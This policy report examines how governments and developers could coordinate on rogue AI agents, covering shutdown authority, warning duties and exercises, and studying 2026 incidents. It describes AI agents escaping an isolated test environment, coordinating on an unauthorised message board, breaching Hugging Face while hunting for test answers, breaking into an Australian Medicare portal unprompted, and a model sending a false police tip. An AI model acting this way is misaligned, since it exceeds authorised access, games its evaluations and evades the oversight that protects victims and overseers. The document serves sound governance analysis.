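For a larger crisis, the country that chairs the Council can activate its political crisis arrangements and bring governments and EU bodies together. Ireland chairs it until 31 December 2026, when Lithuania takes over, so the chair would change during a crisis that ran into January. The arrangements produce shared reports and proposals for ministers, but the chair cannot command the German police. The AI Act leaves open who would lead in a case like Antwerp's, although Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief,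 said in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA.

### Could states share a command?

For technical work, governments could meet the conditions of unified command: joint objectives, one plan, a shared picture of the situation and representatives who can commit resources. Belgian, Dutch and German specialists could agree to trace the agent, divide the logs among themselves and test one repair for all three ports.

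Governments' objectives would be more likely to conflict over a shutdown. The country under attack may want to switch off every copy of the model, while the developer's country relies on it for defence. A government can usually settle a disagreement between two fire services, but no such authority exists above two states. A standing agreement could at least give each country the final say over machines on its territory and require it to explain any refusal to shut them down.

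Representatives to a shared command might also have little authority to commit. An American official, for example, has no general power to stop a model. The command would depend on domestic powers that several members have not yet created, which is another reason to follow IDAIS and build national authorities first.

The 1986 convention on nuclear assistance, the companion to the notification convention, offers a workable rule for foreign help. The country that asks for help normally has overall direction of the work on its territory, while the visiting team's leader directly supervises the team. Foreign AI specialists in Antwerp could work under Belgian direction on these terms. But if the agent was also running in Rotterdam, the Netherlands would direct the work there, and the two governments would still have to agree on a common plan.

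Police forces have coordinated across borders without a single commander. In May 2024, during Operation Endgame, forces in Europe and North America took down or disrupted more than 100 servers that criminals used to spread malicious software. Europol, the EU's police agency, ran a command post, but each force acted under its own country's law. Acting at the same time matters because criminals can move to another server if police seize only one, and an AI agent might do the same.

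When governments act together, the fastest have to wait for the slowest. Suppose an agent is running in four countries, which could stop their copies after two, six, 12 and 30 hours. If they all act at once, the first country has to leave its copy running for another 28 hours. They would do better to disconnect each copy from outside networks as soon as possible and save the common deadline for the final shutdown. Someone has to set that deadline, but that person does not need power over the other governments. The police also had months to prepare, so an AI response would need the contacts, legal papers and rehearsals in place beforehand.

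Governments agree to obey one commander much less often than they agree to notify each other. NATO countries place soldiers under an allied commander, but they keep ultimate authority over them and can refuse certain tasks. They built that trust over decades, with a permanent headquarters and regular exercises. No AI body is likely to gain similar power soon, but a response can work without it if governments can act quickly at home.

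### Sovereignty, secrecy and exclusion

The political obstacle is that the United States is very unlikely to accept an international official with the power to stop an American model. President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in a September speech at the UN (Karadeglija 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The United States also left WHO in January 2026.

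A duty to warn requires much less of governments than shared command does. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the nuclear notification convention, and within days of Trump's speech the United States had agreed to a channel with China. Warnings also help a country keep its sovereignty, because it cannot exercise much control over its power grid if it does not know that an American AI agent is inside. The sovereignty objection is stronger against verification, which might put foreign inspectors inside a company's laboratory.

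Other governments could start sharing warnings without the United States. American developers that sell their most capable models in Europe must report serious incidents to the AI Office, whatever Congress does. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Under such an agreement with Canada, the Commission could pass on warnings about American models. Narcity reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has promised to work with Canada and others on early warnings.

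Military secrecy is harder to deal with, because armed forces and hospitals may use versions of the same model. The nuclear notification convention lets countries decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although all five recognised nuclear powers have declared that they intend to. An AI agreement could make a similar exception, based on how a system is used rather than which model it runs on. If the exception were based on the model, one military contract could exempt a product that millions of people use. A government could still warn others about the effects of a military accident, for example by sending the network addresses to block, without revealing what the system was for.

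Most poorer countries have no frontier AI developer and little influence over those elsewhere, but an escaped agent could damage their banks or run in a data centre on their territory. Chatham House warns that a crisis may shut these countries out of decisions even further. It suggests regional crisis hubs and shared laboratories for examining incidents, and notes that countries such as India, Singapore and the UAE can offer neutral venues or control parts of the supply chain.

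The usual argument for coordinating through a small group is speed, which is a good argument for the technical response. Ten institutes with compatible tools can analyse a model faster than 190 governments can agree on an agenda. But speed is a poor reason to restrict warnings, since sending them to everyone takes little extra effort. A country without AI specialists would also need instructions its own engineers could follow, and a number to call if the instructions did not work.

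## Testing the arrangements: exercises and the incidents of 2026

Governments began rehearsing their responses to AI incidents in 2024, but two real incidents in 2026 tested their arrangements much harder. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it three months later. In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that the agents were its own. In both cases the response depended more on how quickly a warning reached someone who could act on it than on anyone's power to order a shutdown.

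### Exercises since 2024

In a tabletop exercise, officials and companies talk through a scripted crisis and decide how to respond. On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI with the private sector. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. They worked through a cybersecurity incident involving a system that used AI and practised sharing information. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) names some of the companies that took part. A second exercise followed, and CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* also mentions international participants.

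Part of the work was to agree on vocabulary. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that an AI cyber incident could mean a threat to an AI system or to another system that an AI had created. Two years later, an AI agent broke into somebody else's computers, which neither meaning quite describes.

CISA did not reveal the scenario, which Axios describes as standard practice. It put the lessons into the playbook it published in January 2025, but readers cannot tell from the playbook which player failed to warn another or how long a warning took.

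Research groups have played out more extreme cases. In one of RAND's crisis games, "Robot Insurgency", the players act as the President's senior security advisers while cyberattacks hit American infrastructure. They have to respond before they know whether a foreign state, criminals or an AI system acting on its own is responsible, and their choices depend heavily on which it is. The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* covers years rather than hours, and its teams run rival governments and AI companies. Across 43 sessions, its facilitators found that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

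Public health offers a more practical model. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran an exercise, Polaris II, in which several countries practised sharing information, mobilising staff and coordinating across borders in a simulated outbreak.

### What a scripted exercise can show

Scripted exercises are good at exposing faults in a plan. Participants soon notice if two agencies both expect to lead, or if the plan assumes an order that nobody has the power to give. They also meet people they may later have to call in an emergency.

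Players in an exercise usually get their first warning from the script, so the exercise cannot show whether a developer would have noticed the incident or whether anyone would have read the developer's message. The players are also already awake, in the room and expecting an incident.

Taking part in an exercise is weak evidence that a company will report a real incident promptly, because companies have little to lose by being frank in an exercise. OpenAI took part in CISA's exercise on sharing information, yet in 2026 it waited about 30 days to tell an Australian agency about a break-in. The exercise concerned a different sort of incident, so the delay does not prove the exercise was useless.

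Organisers can make an exercise more realistic by removing parts of the script. They can hide the incident in a set of logs instead of announcing it, call the duty number at 03:00 without notice, and send the senior official home so that a deputy has to decide. They should also time every message. Australia has promised something in this direction. *Securing our future*, from its Department of Home Affairs, describes an expanded national programme of cyber exercises to test "real-world coordination and response", within a package worth $89.3 million over four years.

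### Scoring countries from public documents

Few governments publish the results of their exercises, so researchers comparing countries have to rely mostly on laws, plans and announcements. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) grades 24 countries on 22 indicators, using documents of this kind available by 31 August 2026. The top two grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". Researchers in Beijing wrote the report, with contributors from universities, governments' partner bodies and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

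| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 of 24 |
| Coordination between agencies, and dedicated regulators | More than half |
| Emergency response, recovery and review after an incident | About 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Limiting what deployed systems may do | 5 of 24 |

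Most of these governments have arrangements for monitoring AI risks, but only a quarter have stable arrangements for receiving incident reports from those who see the incidents first. The events of 2026 fit this pattern well.

The individual scores are less reliable than the overall pattern. A single grade covers emergency response, coordination, recovery and review, so a country with a good recovery procedure and no AI drills could score the same as one that runs drills but has a poor recovery procedure. Scores may also be too low for governments that keep their plans secret and too high for those that publish untested plans. The World Internet Conference report warns against treating the results as a ranking. It leaves out military AI, and its sample includes only three lower-middle- or low-income countries.

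In Australia, written plans have differed from practice. The national audit office (ANAO) reported in 2024 that 82% of government bodies in a self-assessment said they had an incident response plan. But the auditors found that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, had only "partly effective" arrangements for managing cyber incidents. According to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*, the agency was not well placed to keep services running or recover after a major breach. It accepted the auditors' recommendations, and two years later it received the email about the Medicare portal.

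### The Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an unreleased research model working under reduced safeguards. The agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

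Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference to reconstruct how the company found out. After an internal investigation, OpenAI made an ordinary request for Hugging Face to revoke some of its credentials, and confirmed the link when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

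CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. The company had not applied those safeguards to the systems where it was testing its riskiest models.

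On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks, published their own analysis. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July. An analysis of that week can explain the attack, but most of the missed warnings came earlier, so readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account of why nobody stopped the agents in May or June.

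The independent work was still useful. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face wrote in its post-mortem that the agents were searching its datasets for answers that would help them pass a test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. The difference matters to a victim trying to work out which files the agents were looking for.

OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first notice that by late July the response involved METR, Redwood, engineers at both companies and the security firm CrowdStrike, which was checking what had happened in both companies' networks and to other third parties. None of these organisations is a public body, so a government that wanted an independent view would have had to ask one of them or send its own testers.

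### The Medicare portal breach

Australia's case began on 18 June 2026 US time, which was early on 19 June in Canberra. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal, where it read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. The portal held aggregate statistics rather than patients' records. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) quotes the Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, calling the information "not particularly sensitive".

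The harm was small, but the delays were not. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* follows them almost hour by hour, using emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Together with the date of discovery in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, they give these intervals:

| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
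| From the break-in until OpenAI noticed it | 18 June to 11 August | 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 11 August to 10 September | 30 days |
| From the email's arrival until someone at the agency saw it | 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | About 4 days |
| From then until the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard | 15 to 19 September | About 4 days |

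The first two intervals add up to the 84 days that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about. OpenAI said in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* that it spent the 30 days between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". A 72-hour reporting duty would have cut those 30 days to three and the total to 57. It would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, because OpenAI found the break-in only when it searched back through billions of evaluation and training runs.

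On 26 August, two weeks after it discovered the break-in, OpenAI published its plan to centralise and strengthen its incident response. It did not email Services Australia until 15 days later, and it used a mailbox for tips from the public. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, but nobody used these high-level contacts to pass on the warning.

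Services Australia's own weak point was the mailbox. Its security operations centre worked around the clock, but staff checked the mailbox only once a day, and on the first day they missed the email. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke says attackers now exploit a newly found weakness in about 10 hours. If he is right, a criminal who found the same flaw could have used it well before anyone opened OpenAI's message. An unannounced test email would have exposed this problem with little effort.

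Once the staff had read the email, they handled it competently as a software flaw. They confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber intelligence agency, then took the portal offline within an hour. But they graded the incident "low" in impact, and the first written briefing for the minister said it had no regulatory implications. The grade was right about the data, but in giving it the staff overlooked that an AI agent had broken into a government server without anyone telling it to, which was new to Australia and could happen again elsewhere.

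The AI Safety Institute was best placed to see this but was the last to hear. On 19 September an adviser asked whether the agency had involved the institute, and the agency's security chief said it had not, because his team had focused on the cyber side. The adviser suggested telling the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The government still depended on OpenAI to explain what the agent had done, and was not confident it knew until a technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese told the public two days later.

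### Which laws would have helped?

California's SB 53 was the most relevant reporting law in force when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack. Nobody had been hurt, so only the law's clause on deception could have required OpenAI to report it. The agents' secret message board suggests that the clause applied, though OpenAI could argue that the agents were exploiting computers, as the test asked, rather than deceiving the company. If the law did apply, OpenAI had 15 days from 20 July to report, until 4 August. The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models is less likely to have applied, because the break-in probably did not cause any of the lasting harms listed in the AI Act.

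The proposed FRONTIER Act might have produced an earlier warning, because its 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A regulator could argue that OpenAI's engineers held that belief when they saw models leaving their test environments, weeks before the breach. The bill would have helped Australia less, because a report in August about the Medicare portal would have gone to an official in Washington, and OpenAI would not have had to tell the agency whose server its agent had entered.

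No Australian law required OpenAI to report either. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that disclosure was entirely up to the company, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One of them was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). That does not create a duty or set a start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. A parliamentary committee has since called for clear deadlines too, and for limits on how regulators may use companies' reports against them, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

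In Australia, the most useful activation trigger would have been one based on what the agent did. For example, any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a government system could require the cyber agency and the AI Safety Institute to hold a joint call within an hour, whatever the damage. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered either breach, because it excludes tests. But the Hugging Face incident would have qualified for escalation under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, because until 20 July no developer had confirmed that it could stop the agents.

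Nobody had a dedicated power to order OpenAI to stop either system. By the time officials could have known whom to order, the attack on Hugging Face had ended and the Medicare agent had long since finished. Both victims had to protect themselves, Hugging Face by revoking credentials and Services Australia by closing its portal. A shutdown power could still be useful, because the next agent may still be running, but the government would first have to identify whom to order, which in July would have taken a week.

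| Question | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Which reporting duty applied? | In force: SB 53, arguably. Proposed: FRONTIER Act, within 72 hours | In force: nothing that clearly applied. Proposed: an Australian duty with no deadline yet |
| Would a trigger have fired? | In force: nothing specific to AI. Proposed: Kill Switch Act, probably not | In force: nothing specific to AI. Proposed: Kill Switch Act, probably not |
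| Who could have ordered action? | In force: nobody with a general power over the model. Proposed: the Secretary of Commerce or of Homeland Security | In force: Services Australia, over its portal only. Proposed: an Australian AI regulator |
| Who had the expertise? | OpenAI, Hugging Face, CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood. In force: nothing that gave officials a general right to their evidence | OpenAI for the agent; Services Australia and ASD for the portal. In force: nothing that brought in the AI Safety Institute |
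| Who told whom? | Hugging Face told the public; OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face. In force: no AI law that required OpenAI to warn its victim | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which told ASD, then ministers. In force: nothing that required OpenAI's email |

Criminal law did not fill the gap in Australia. ITPro notes that the country prohibits computer intrusions, and Albanese's government asked whether OpenAI might have committed an offence. HeadTopics reports that police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Prosecutors would also have had to address intent, since OpenAI had not asked its agent to break in. The government is now considering making it an offence to fail to prevent such conduct.

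### Other delays in 2026

Anthropic, like OpenAI, found out late. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. The public therefore learned of the earliest breaches after three to four months. By Hoefer's dates, Anthropic took at least seven weeks to notice that another of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Judging the containment failure that Google confirmed in September requires knowing when it happened, when Google noticed it, and when Google told anyone affected.

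The date a company publicly discloses an incident does not reliably show how quickly it warned the victim. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, together with six cases, which did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". It is reasonable to delay publication while a victim repairs its system, and Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish without mutual agreement. But the framework would be more reassuring if it set a deadline in hours for telling the victim, separate from the deadline for public disclosure.

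### Signs of a working arrangement

A good plan lists a duty officer by role, with a telephone number and a deputy, for every hour of the week, and specifies what the officer may do without asking for approval. It need not publish names. Services Australia had staff on duty all night, but they could act on an outside warning only if it reached them. An outsider can check a plan by asking which number a developer would call at 03:00, and whether the person who answers knows how to reach the AI testing institute.

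One successful test call is little evidence that a hotline works reliably. If a government tests its hotline ten times without warning and someone answers every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 successful tests in a row, or just under 14 months of weekly calls. Governments should call at night, on weekends and on holidays, and require the person who answers to pass a message to a real decision-maker.

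A developer or agency that takes warnings seriously can say how long each stage took for its last few warnings, from the event to detection, from detection to telling the victim, and from the victim's inbox to someone with the power to act. The Medicare figures are embarrassing, but they show where to spend money. OpenAI needs to monitor its internal agents as they work, and Services Australia needed to forward emails from its mailbox to people who were already awake. Reports should give the longest delay as well as the average, because an average alone would hide the worst case.

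OpenAI did better at publishing findings about the Hugging Face attack than the Australian government did about the Medicare incident. Within 37 days of tracing the attack, OpenAI had published its own report and let outsiders publish theirs, though it restricted the dates their reports covered. Australia released its review's recommendations but withheld the findings. The most informative public record came from almost 100 pages of correspondence that a senator had requested. To be useful, the findings published after each event need to include what failed, who will fix it and by when. The next exercise should start with the same failure to see whether it happens again.
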